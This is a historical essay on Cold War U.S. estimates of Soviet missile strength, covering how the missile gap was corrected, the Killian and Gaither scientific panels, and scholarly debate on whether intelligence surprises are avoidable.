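The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates of Soviet ICBM strength "reasonable, although erroneous". That description fits the belief that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it kept testing, but it overstates how reasonable the numbers were, since the agencies had derived them largely from assumptions about Soviet aims and factories.

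### How the correction came about

The U-2 had photographed launch facilities at Tyuratam that turned out to resemble those at the operational bases, but it had made too few flights to settle how many bases there were. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. Powers had been on his way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other targets. Parkinson and Potter believe his pictures would have shown launch facilities at both, more than a year before the agencies lowered their estimate.

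That August a satellite of the secret Corona programme brought back the first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. They were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and taking them put no pilot at risk. They contained no direct evidence of ICBM bases. In October Proctor, who now led a task force of about 30 missile analysts, reported that he could not yet foresee a major breakthrough. The next successful satellite, launched on 10 December, photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and Proctor's task force used its pictures to write a report on Plesetsk.

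Meanwhile, analysts were learning why the Soviet Union might have built so few missiles. On 25 October 1960, Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to Tyuratam and that testing there then stopped for three months. Secret sources later reported an explosion that killed or injured hundreds of people. A new ICBM, the SS-7, had blown up during its first launch.

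Further launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was testing the new missile, the SS-7. It was smaller than the SS-6, and crews could store fuel in it. The SS-6 needed an enormous launch base and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders therefore had a good reason to build only a few SS-6s and wait for the SS-7. This gave analysts an explanation for the lack of bases, which made it easier to believe.

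Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the most direct account of Soviet policy. He had contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a CIA report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM force when he had practically none. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because it could direct its whole economy to building them. He later supplied secret military documents on how the missile forces were organised.

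Three weeks after the report, the majority still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. Their caution was understandable, because a single informant can be mistaken, and Moscow would have had an obvious reason to plant a false one to reassure Washington. But Inlow recalled that the report made him realise how weak the evidence for large-scale production and deployment had been.

Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 settled the question. They revealed two ICBM complexes, and by September the agencies had listed five confirmed or possible ones, including two in places nobody had suspected. The agencies judged that they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. On 21 September they issued NIE 11-8/1-61, which lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to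 deploy only a small force of SS-6s and to press on with a better missile.

Even this was probably a little high, since the CIA later counted only four in the middle of the year. The forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, however, was correct, as the Soviet Union had 91. Air Force intelligence still disagreed and expected about 250.

### What Khrushchev gained and lost

In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, a study for RAND, Horelick and Rush (1965) treat the missile claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political purposes. They contrast what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. The American agencies took a similar view of Khrushchev's motives in June 1961. They thought Soviet leaders had long felt encircled by a stronger enemy and saw missiles as a way to deter it. They also thought the leaders hoped to make Washington hesitate in local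 crises and to weaken its allies' trust. The agencies noted that the leaders had begun to exploit the ICBM before they had any ready for use.

The political results were modest. Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty, but NATO stayed united and his campaign over Berlin faded in the first half of 1959. However, a senior delegate at the United Nations told Time that the speech about sausages had increased alarm about the cold war. Khrushchev may also have thought that a reputation for strength would protect the Soviet Union until the SS-7 was ready, and no country attacked it in that period.

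The exaggeration also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he enlarged the programmes for Polaris, a missile launched from submarines, and Minuteman, an ICBM kept ready in underground silos. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Khrushchev lost the benefit of the bluff in the autumn of 1961. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union had "well under 50" ICBMs. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced that even after an attack, American forces could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

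It is hard to say how much of the American build-up Khrushchev's boasts caused. Eisenhower had started both programmes, and Kennedy kept expanding them after he learned that the missile gap did not exist. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the alarm to the real Soviet advances of 1957 and to public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The boasts probably added to the pressure on both presidents, but the first ICBM flight and Sputnik would have caused much of it anyway.

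By 1962 the Soviet Union was well behind in ICBMs but had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which may be one reason Khrushchev tried to put some in Cuba. His successors set out to catch up with the American force, and this time U.S. intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet effort. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* (1996), the agencies' forecasts in the 1960s did not allow for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the number of American missiles.

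## Eisenhower's outside scientific panels, from Killian to Gaither

Many of the officials who estimated Soviet forces worked for military services that wanted to buy weapons, and Eisenhower wanted advice from people without that interest. In 1954 he set up a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the danger of surprise attack. In 1957 a second panel, first led by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, began by studying fallout shelters and ended by proposing $44 billion of new defence spending. Both panels saw secret intelligence, but neither predicted Soviet weapons much better than the agencies did. The Killian panel was far more useful than the Gaither panel because it helped to create the U-2 spy plane, which gave the agencies a way to check their predictions.

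### The Killian panel

In mid-1953 an American military attaché saw the new Bison bomber at an airfield near Moscow, and Eisenhower began to worry that the Soviet Union might use such aircraft in a surprise attack. On 27 March 1954 he took the problem to the Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization. Killian and other members proposed a larger study, and in July Eisenhower authorised the Technological Capabilities Panel.

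Welzenbach reports in *Science and Technology*, a history written for the CIA, that Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers. Marshall Holloway of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory led a group of ten on American offensive forces, and Leland Haworth of Brookhaven National Laboratory led twelve on continental defence. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid instant camera, led the intelligence group. He thought a committee should fit into a taxi and chose only five colleagues, among them the lens designer James Baker, the physicist Edward Purcell and the mathematician John Tukey.

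From September 1954 the groups spent 20 weeks questioning the armed services and intelligence agencies, which gave the groups access to their secret programmes. Land recalled that the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence could not answer his group's questions. The panel's report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, reached Eisenhower in February 1955. The panel wrote that spying inside the Soviet Union produced little of significance, and that science and technology could do better.

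The report included a timetable of how American and Soviet strength would change, parts of which Killian later quoted in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*. The panel expected the United States to have a very great offensive advantage until some time between 1958 and 1960. After that, the country might be in danger of surprise attack and possible defeat if the Soviet Union acquired multi-megaton bombs and the means to deliver them before the United States had built adequate warning and defences and made its own bombers less vulnerable. Whichever side got an ICBM first could gain an advantage in this period. Eventually both would have so many large weapons that neither could win. The timetable was therefore partly an argument for acting before 1958.

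Eisenhower took the timetable seriously. In August 1955 he said that the government had relied on it in everything, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). At the same meeting Robert Sprague, a consultant to the panel, said its members now expected the American advantage to end nearer 1958 than 1960, because of new intelligence on Soviet means of delivery. The following February the Council's planning staff also wrote, in the State Department's *Memorandum by the NSC Planning Board*, that American superiority would last until some time in 1958.

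The minutes do not record what the new intelligence was, but Sprague spoke only weeks after the misleading display of Bisons over Moscow. If the display influenced the panel, its members made the same mistake as the agencies, with less excuse. The State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* records that in February they had urged the CIA to find some new technique "for the discovery of hoaxes".

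### Missiles, the U-2 and a satellite

The panel recommended that the Council recognise the Air Force's ICBM programme as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority" (Air Force Historical Foundation, *February 13, 1955*). It also wanted a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, argued that such a missile, fired from overseas bases, would cancel out the Soviet Union's advantage if it built an ICBM first. Others doubted that the bases would always be available.

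Eisenhower was uneasy about both weapons. He told the Council in August that if missiles were the only means of waging war, he would never wage it, and that he wanted a few as a threat but not a thousand. But he gave the ICBM programme the highest priority that September. The panel had judged correctly that the Soviet Union might be first with an ICBM, and the higher priority probably helped the United States get its own sooner.

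Kelly Johnson, a designer at the Lockheed aircraft company, had proposed the very high-flying spy plane that became the U-2, and the Air Force had turned it down. Land's group examined the idea and thought it would work. In late October 1954, more than three months before the panel finished its report, Land and Killian took the proposal to Eisenhower, who asked many hard questions and then approved it. He wanted to keep the project away from the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries of the services, so he gave it to the CIA, with Air Force support. David adds that Eisenhower insisted on reviewing the plans for every overflight himself.

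Land's own reason for preferring the CIA, according to Heitchue (2025) in *Edwin Land's Cold War Intelligence Legacy*, was that a military aircraft over Soviet territory would be a dangerous provocation. On 5 November he wrote to Allen Dulles that overflight was urgent and already feasible. The National Security Archive regards this letter as a turning point in the CIA's history because it drew an agency built around spies into advanced technology. The panel left the U-2 out of its main report so that fewer people would know about the aircraft. Welzenbach writes that a second restricted paper proposed the missile-firing submarine that became Polaris.

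Land had told Eisenhower that the aircraft could find and photograph the Bison fleet. The aircraft did, and the photographs showed that the agencies had overestimated Soviet bomber production. The panel had found a way to count the bombers rather than making a better estimate itself.

The panel also recommended a very small satellite and a re-examination of the law on "freedom of space", as NSC 5520, the satellite policy of May 1955, acknowledges. This advice contributed to the plan to use a scientific satellite to set a legal precedent for reconnaissance and to the choice of Vanguard, and so indirectly to American embarrassment over Sputnik.

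### From shelters to strategy

The second panel grew out of a debate about civil defence. On 4 April 1957 the Council ordered several studies of a national shelter programme, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. For one of them, the Science Advisory Committee formed a panel to compare "active" ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack, such as shooting down bombers, with "passive" ones, such as shelters. The Council also asked the panel to consider how well American forces deterred an attack.

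That addition let the panel turn a study of shelters into a review of strategy. Its members reasoned that preventing a war would protect civilians best, and that this depended on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC). They therefore gave the highest value to protecting and strengthening SAC, and a lower value to shelters.

Gaither, who chaired the board of RAND, fell ill in September, and Sprague took over. More than ninety people took part in the group, whose official name was the Security Resources Panel. They decided early not to "try for invention" but to review the many studies that others had already made (Security Resources Panel, 1957). They presented their report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, to the Council on 7 November 1957, about a month after Sputnik.

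The panel thought Soviet military strength was growing alarmingly fast. Soviet spending on the armed forces and heavy industry already equalled American spending, although the Soviet economy was little more than a third as large. The panel warned that if Soviet military spending continued to grow as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed level, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much as the United States within ten years. Starting from rough equality, that would take growth of about 7 per cent a year.

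Congress later printed the panel's full timetable in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel divided the future into four periods:

- **Until 1959 or early 1960**, the United States could make a decisive nuclear attack, but a surprise attack in a quiet period might destroy most of SAC on the ground. Soviet bombers were just as exposed.
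- **Until 1961 or 1962**, the Soviet Union would probably have a significant ICBM force and the United States would not. SAC could be "completely vulnerable".
- **Until some time between 1970 and 1975**, both countries would have many missiles, and an attack by either could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters.
- **After that**, each might be able to kill nearly everyone in the other's cities, and a temporary technical lead could tempt either side. The panel called this an "extremely unstable equilibrium".

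For the second period, the panel thought the Soviets might have 100 ICBMs by late 1959, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*. This was more alarming than the intelligence agencies' estimate of March 1957, which predated the first Soviet ICBM flight. By January 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles by mid-1959, even earlier than the panel had projected. The August test and the Sputniks had made both the panel and the agencies more alarmed.

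### The proposals and Eisenhower's answer

The panel proposed spending $19 billion over five years on its most valuable measures. It wanted SAC to keep bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, spread them over more bases and shelter them against blast. It also wanted to raise the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. A further $25 billion would go mainly on air defence, missile defence and nationwide fallout shelters. In 1961, its most expensive year, the programme would have added nearly a third to a defence budget of $38 billion.

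The panel based its case for fallout shelters on casualty estimates. It expected an attack that landed 2,500 megatons on a mixture of cities and military targets to cause casualties among about half of an unprotected population. Shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties, or almost 50 million among the 200 million Americans the panel expected by 1966. The panel admitted that conditions for the survivors might be harsh, but thought they could rebuild.

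Eisenhower thanked the panel warmly but resisted its programme. He told the Council that the country should "neither become panicked nor allow ourselves to be complacent", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). He asked how much of the national income Americans would be willing to give up, and whether the panel wanted to bring back government controls on the economy. He said a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people.

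John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, objected that the panel had treated a political and economic struggle as a purely military one. He noted that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. He also thought that if Americans built shelters and their allies could not, Washington could "write off all of our European Allies". John McCloy, one of the panel's senior advisers, had reservations about the shelters too.

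Nobody in the recorded discussion challenged the forecast of Soviet missiles. Eisenhower was right to doubt that the country needed the whole programme, but the reasons he gave were about money, public opinion and allies. He does not seem to have had a better estimate of his own.

Eisenhower's officials refused only one of the panel's 26 recommendations outright, the blast shelters for SAC's aircraft. They agreed to raise the number of bombers on alert from 157, a tenth of the force, to 515 by mid-1959. They cut back the more expensive proposals. The Defense Department planned 130 ICBMs by mid-1963 instead of 600, and half the shorter-range missiles that the panel wanted. The nationwide shelters were never built. The department expected to spend $2.64 billion above the $38 billion level over two years, whereas the panel had asked for $4.7 billion in 1959 alone.

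At the end of the November meeting Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the matter stayed secret. It stayed secret for about six weeks, until the reporter Chalmers Roberts published most of the recommendations in the *Washington Post* in December. According to January 1958 Council minutes kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, Vice President Richard Nixon saw little harm in releasing the recommendations but thought releasing the timetable would be dangerous because of its effect on allies and other countries. The leak gave Eisenhower's critics what looked like expert confirmation of the missile gap.

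### The forecasts and what happened

| Panel | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Killian | The United States might be in danger of defeat as early as 1958 | The Soviet Union had a small heavy-bomber force and no ICBMs ready for use |
| Gaither | 100 Soviet ICBMs possible by late 1959 | None on operational launchers in January 1960, four in mid-1960 |
| Gaither | SAC possibly "completely vulnerable" to missiles from 1959 to 1961 or 1962 | Four Soviet launchers in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
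| Gaither | Some defence against ICBMs on both sides by the middle of the 1961–1975 period | American missile defences still in research and development in 1967; a treaty limited them in 1972 |
| Gaither | Solid-fuelled, more accurate missiles in production from 1970–1975 | Solid-fuelled Polaris in service in 1960 and Minuteman in 1962 |

The last row shows an error in the opposite direction. The Gaither panel expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM much sooner than it did, but expected better, solid-fuel missiles much later than American industry produced them. Solid-fuel missiles can stand ready in silos or submarines, where an enemy cannot easily destroy them, and the panel recommended speeding up Polaris for this reason. Still, it exaggerated the Soviet threat and underestimated how soon the United States would have an answer to it.

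The panel was most reliable when it described American forces. After the November meeting, Sprague told Eisenhower privately how few of SAC's bombers could have taken off within the likely warning time on a recent day when they were not on alert. Anyone with access could check this. The problem was also partly known already, since the Council had asked for a briefing on SAC's vulnerability after the Killian report in 1955.

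### Prudence or alarm?

Defenders of the Gaither panel can say that it was planning for a danger nobody could measure. The panel wrote that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and it urged the government to collect more even at some risk. But new radars and bases take years to build. Even under existing plans, the first of three stations that could warn of a missile attack would not open until late 1959. If the Soviet launch sites had existed and Washington had waited for photographs of them before starting work, the warning system would have come too late. Preparing needlessly would have wasted some billions of dollars, but the country might not have survived an attack for which it was unprepared.

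Critics answer that the panel turned a possibility into an expectation. It first described a threat that "may become critical" in 1959, then a Soviet force that would "probably" exist by then, and concluded that the risk of not acting at once would be unacceptable. It also wrote that the evidence "clearly indicates" a growing threat, even though it complained of having too few facts. When the Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the report in 1976, it called the panel's views of Soviet strength "unduly alarmist" and blamed straight-line projections of Soviet growth. The committee also argued that adding weapons as insurance might increase the danger, because it could provoke the other side into building more.

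The panel ended its timetable by stressing the importance of a dependable agreement to limit arms, so the committee exaggerated when it complained that the panel had entirely neglected arms control.

Disaster would come in the panel's second period only if the Soviet Union deployed a large missile force quickly, SAC remained exposed, the missiles worked, and Soviet leaders decided to attack. If, for illustration, each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. A reader who saw only the description of the disaster might think it far more likely, but a government might still reasonably spend a great deal to avoid a 6 per cent chance of destruction.

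Keeping more bombers on alert was cheap and made sense even if the Soviet Union never built an ICBM, because its bombers could already attack. The case for 600 American ICBMs depended much more on the forecast of Soviet ICBMs. Eisenhower's officials roughly followed this distinction when they accepted the alert and cut the proposed missile force, which seems to have been a sensible compromise given what they knew.

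### Why the Killian panel achieved more

The two panels had similar access to secrets, although only some members of the Gaither panel saw the most sensitive intelligence. They also drew on the same circle of people, including Sprague, the historian James Baxter and General James Doolittle, who all worked on both. Talent and clearance therefore explain little of the difference in the panels' results.

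The difference between the two panels owes much to what each had to find out. Land's group asked how the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had, and looked for an instrument to do it. The Gaither panel had to recommend defences against a threat that the intelligence agencies described to it. Since it took their estimates as its starting point, it could hardly act as a check on them, even with ninety experts.

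Outside experts can do better when they have something physical to examine. Hans Bethe's panel had debris from the Soviet bomb of August 1953 and correctly concluded that it was not a two-stage weapon. In 1957 there was no such physical evidence of Soviet missile deployment. Laurence Hyland's panel knew a great deal about rockets, but its members also thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of ICBMs by late 1962.

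Eisenhower valued Killian's colleagues because they seemed to want to help the country rather than themselves. Their independence from the armed services removed one source of bias, but not all of them. Several members of both panels worked for companies or laboratories that developed military equipment. People also tend to recommend what they know. Land's group of camera and optics experts recommended a camera in an aircraft, which happened to be what the government lacked. An advisory panel may also fear missing a real danger more than raising a false alarm, because it doesn't have to fund the response.

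Killian and Land were also closer to the President, and could take a single proposal to him in private and get a decision. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that in March 1955 they briefed him and a few officials on intelligence in his office before the full Council met. At the main meeting, Eisenhower asked the scientists about his own idea of banning nuclear tests above 100 kilotons, and they advised against it. The Gaither panel, by contrast, presented dozens of pages of advice to a crowded Council, and Eisenhower apologised for having too little time to discuss it. Sprague got his private meeting afterwards, but by then the panel had tied its best evidence, on SAC's readiness, to a very expensive programme.

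### Scientists in the White House

On the evening of 7 November 1957, hours after the Gaither presentation, Eisenhower announced on television that Killian would become his special assistant for science and technology. He also moved the Science Advisory Committee out of the Office of Defense Mobilization and into his own executive office, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Killian chaired it and regularly attended National Security Council meetings. Sputnik prompted these changes, but Eisenhower chose Killian largely because of his work on the earlier panel.

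A standing committee, unlike a panel that dissolved after reporting, could return to a problem as the evidence changed. The Gaither panel had urged the government to defend SAC's bases against ICBMs with existing anti-aircraft missiles, but the Defense Department found that these would be of little use. Killian's committee later studied Nike-Zeus, a new system designed to shoot down missiles, and judged that it could not protect American retaliatory forces before 1964 or 1965. The committee thought dispersing, hardening, moving and quickly launching those forces would be more reliable and cheaper. Killian told Eisenhower that the committee was not asking for a larger military budget and would prefer to take the money from less useful programmes.

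Killian also led a board of private citizens that Eisenhower appointed in January 1956 to oversee the intelligence agencies, partly to head off a similar committee in Congress. In October 1957 the board reviewed the Air Force's plans for a reconnaissance satellite. Heitchue writes that its members were sceptical because the Air Force wanted to send pictures to the ground electronically and was more interested in warning of an attack than in peacetime intelligence. The board thought only a satellite that returned its film to earth was practical.

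Early in 1958 Killian and Land persuaded Eisenhower to separate a reconnaissance satellite from the Air Force programme and put the CIA in charge of it, as he had done with the U-2. Land then went to CIA headquarters and told a surprised Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project, that he would direct this one too. The project became Corona, whose photographs ended the belief in a missile gap.

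## Could better analysis have prevented these surprises?

The belief in a missile gap ended because satellites supplied new evidence. It is harder to say whether analysts could have avoided that mistake, or the earlier one about the atomic bomb, with the evidence they already had. Intelligence scholars have debated similar questions since the 1960s and fall roughly into two schools. The orthodox school holds that ambiguous evidence, human psychology and the workings of large organisations make some surprise unavoidable. The reformist school holds that better collection, better analysis or closer links between analysts and leaders can prevent much of it.

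### The orthodox and reformist schools

The orthodox view goes back to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. As Azar Gat summarises her argument in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, an article for the Israeli research institute INSS, intelligence services receive thousands of reports before an attack. Some are real signs of what is coming and the rest are misleading "noise", and no one can reliably tell them apart until afterwards. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling added that people tend not to act until they are certain the crisis has come, and by then it is usually too late.

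Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that better analysis alone cannot prevent failure, because leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The usual reforms, such as appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. One of his footnotes describes how a false alarm can weaken a later warning. David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, lost credibility when an attack that his command had thought fairly likely in May 1973 did not come. He was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues. Handel drew similarly pessimistic conclusions from the 1973 war, though he thought its lessons could reduce the effects of an attack.

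Gat lists 13 wars and invasions between 1904 and 1990 that began with an attempt at surprise, and every attempt succeeded. In *Strategic Surprise*, a reply to Gat, Barnea (2025) objects that this makes surprise seem inevitable. He points out that the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 surprised Washington, but Israel's foreign intelligence service had warned its government a year earlier, and Israel had stockpiled oil. If one service can foresee an event that another misses, the failure was probably avoidable. The British forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb also supports this argument, since it was more than two years closer to the actual date than the American one.

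Both schools built their theories mainly on surprise attacks, and some orthodox arguments are weaker for weapons programmes. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, imagined two parrots, one predicting war every day and the other predicting peace. The second parrot is right for thousands of days, so people stop listening to the first. But a state that keeps working on an atomic bomb will probably get one, so a year without a test is much less reassuring than a year without a war.

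A correct warning of attack can look wrong afterwards, because the attacker may call off the operation once the victim mobilises. Stalin, by contrast, was unlikely to abandon his atomic bomb because the CIA had guessed when it would be ready. Technical estimates are therefore easier to judge as right or wrong, and analysts usually have years to revise them. However, preconceptions and rivalry between agencies can distort them as badly as they distort warnings of attack.

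### Seven estimates compared

| Estimate | Outcome | Error | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1949: first atomic bomb most probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Three years and ten months too late | Calcium shipments, heavy-water production, prewar ore surveys |
| June 1953: full-scale hydrogen test based on Fuchs very unlikely before mid-1954 | Layered bomb, August 1953 | Ten months too late, if read as covering every design | Fuchs's disclosures, some basic research |
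| May 1955: ten-megaton weapons possible by mid-1956 | Two-stage bomb of about three megatons, November 1955 | Date about right, yield too high | Mostly American experience |
| March 1957: satellite possible in 1957 | October 1957 | None | Soviet announcements, a rocket inferred from other missile work |
| March 1957: first ICBM unit in 1960 or 1961 | Four launchers by mid-1960 | None | Tests of shorter-range missiles |
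| December 1957: ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959 | Still four in mid-1961 | At least two years too early | Two missile flights, two Sputniks |
| February 1960: 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | Four | 35 to 50 times too high | Slow testing, no base found beyond the test range |

The agencies had almost no direct evidence for the good forecasts they made in March 1957 and a good deal for the bad one they made in July 1949, so the amount of evidence does not explain which estimates succeeded. The good forecasts were about when Soviet engineers could do something that American engineers were also close to doing. The worst forecast, made in February 1960, was about how many missiles Soviet leaders would choose to deploy.

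### What different analysis would have changed

Critics of the 1949 estimate say that the analysts should have made more of the calcium reports. The analysts did use them, but they scaled down the programme the reports implied to fit their low figures for uranium ore. If they had trusted the reports instead, their earliest date for a Soviet bomb would have stayed at mid-1950, because it depended on when they thought the first Soviet reactor had started. But their most probable date included three years of delay, added mainly for lack of uranium. With one year of delay, an arbitrary but moderate figure, that date would have been mid-1951, which would have roughly halved the error and put them close to the British estimate.

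It is unclear whether the better date would have changed policy. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement. He might have ignored a forecast of 1951 as easily as one of 1953, although the earlier date might have made it harder for officials to cut the budget for detecting tests.

In *The Nuclear Spies*, Vince Houghton blames the failure on organisation. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the United States had produced good intelligence on the German atomic programme because General Groves controlled the whole effort, and that it did worse against the Soviet Union because the work was less centralised. This explanation has some force, since the generalists who wrote the CIA's papers in 1949 were out of touch with the specialists. But Groves had expected the Soviet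 bomb even later than the analysts did, so the official estimate might well have been even further off if he had stayed in charge.

Centralisation also has a drawback. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts warned that centres meant to combine the work of several agencies can reduce competition between analysts. In 1960 that competition produced the lower missile forecasts of the Army and Navy.

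Nobody could have predicted the date of the first Soviet hydrogen test far in advance, because even the Soviet designers could not. A spy who had read the government's order of February 1950 would have reported that the test was planned for June 1952, fourteen months before it took place. Of all the Soviet cases, this one best supports the orthodox school, since the missing information did not yet exist. Reformists can reply that Washington needed to know about the programme more than it needed a test date, and that the same spy would have revealed the programme.

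Better analysis could have done little to prevent the surprise of Sputnik, because the agencies had predicted the right year. Roberta Wohlstetter wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". Eisenhower had heard the warning and decided that other things mattered more. Publishing the forecast would have helped more than improving it, since the launch might then have looked less like a failure.

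Better collection would have improved estimates of the Soviet missile force more than better reasoning. In August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief correctly argued that the failed search for bases was evidence against a large force. Yet the Army expected 50 launchers in mid-1961, about twelve times the actual number. If Francis Gary Powers had completed his U-2 flight in May 1960, his photographs would probably have corrected more of the error.

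### Hindsight

Anyone judging these estimates today knows what happened, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, known as hindsight bias, by giving people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory about one chance in three. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying that the British had won, and on average they put the chance at more than half. People told of a different outcome rated that one as more likely instead. The outcome people read also affected which facts they thought were important, and most did not notice its influence.

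Hindsight sets in quickly. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), Roberta Wohlstetter wrote that recalling the atmosphere of September and October 1962 already seemed almost as difficult as recreating the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

It is fair to call an error preventable if a colleague could have raised the objection at the time, using papers the agencies already had. Several of the errors were preventable by this test. In mid-1949 the calcium and ore figures contradicted each other, and a colleague could have asked which was weaker. In June 1953 the agencies could have said how likely they were to notice a Soviet hydrogen programme if there was one. The estimators of December 1957 knew that they had picked the figures of 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily, as they admitted the following August.

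Other clues seem obvious only in hindsight. Lowenhaupt understood what the new purity limits for calcium meant only after he learned when the Soviet reactor had started. In July 1957 the CIA had a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite would be launched in September or October, but it also had remarks that suggested otherwise. In February 1960 analysts had little reason to suspect that Soviet leaders were waiting for a better missile.

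The reformists therefore have a good case about some of the errors, including the largest. But as the calcium example suggests, correcting the visible mistakes would often have improved an estimate without making it correct.

### Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

It is hard to judge the quality of analysis from a single estimate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who claims a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to check, across many forecasts, whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

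Seven estimates are too few to show how often intelligence estimates failed. If four of the seven in the table count as failures, the standard 95 per cent confidence range for the true failure rate would run from about 18 to 90 per cent, even if the seven were a random sample. They are far from random, because historians write about estimates that went badly wrong or concerned dramatic events. If an agency got 180 of 200 estimates right, but historians described 10 of the 20 failures and only 4 of the successes, their readers would see failure in 71 per cent of cases when the true rate was 10 per cent.

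Gat considers this objection to his list and rejects it, arguing that historians would know of any surprise attack that had failed at the start of a war. He is probably right about attacks that went ahead, but his list still leaves out any that an attacker abandoned because the victim looked ready, which would count as successes for the warning system.

A few researchers have scored larger sets of estimates. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with the facts. He found that American and British intelligence was correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while the continental European services he studied were wrong half the time. Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80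 per cent of those he could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures.

Miller's result is good evidence for the reformists, because the orthodox school expects the benefits of reform to fade. But the high scores may somewhat overstate the analysts' skill, since most countries never tried to build a bomb and "no" was often an easy answer.

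The researchers disagree about whether underestimates or overestimates were more common. Bollfrass found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) found that most forecasts had expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo also sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. The researchers may be measuring different things, since forecasters could expect too many countries to seek the bomb and still underestimate the progress of those that did.

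In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made by American defence secretaries between 1962 and 1971, with the numbers the Soviet Union later had. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high only twice, and the top of the range only nine times. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged two-thirds of the real number. Many of the predictions concern the same forces in successive years, so they are not independent tests, but the underestimation is too consistent to be chance.

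Wohlstetter thought a public error pushes forecasters towards the opposite error. The agencies had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could test an ICBM, overestimated its missile force after Sputnik, and then, embarrassed by the missile gap, underestimated the force for a decade. If he is right, analysts learn from failure, but they may learn the wrong lesson. An analyst who concluded from the 1949 atomic test that the Soviet Union was always ahead of schedule would have overestimated its missile force in 1960.

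None of these studies scores every American estimate of Soviet weapons from 1946 to 1961, so nobody can say whether the seven in the table are typical.

### Preparing instead of predicting

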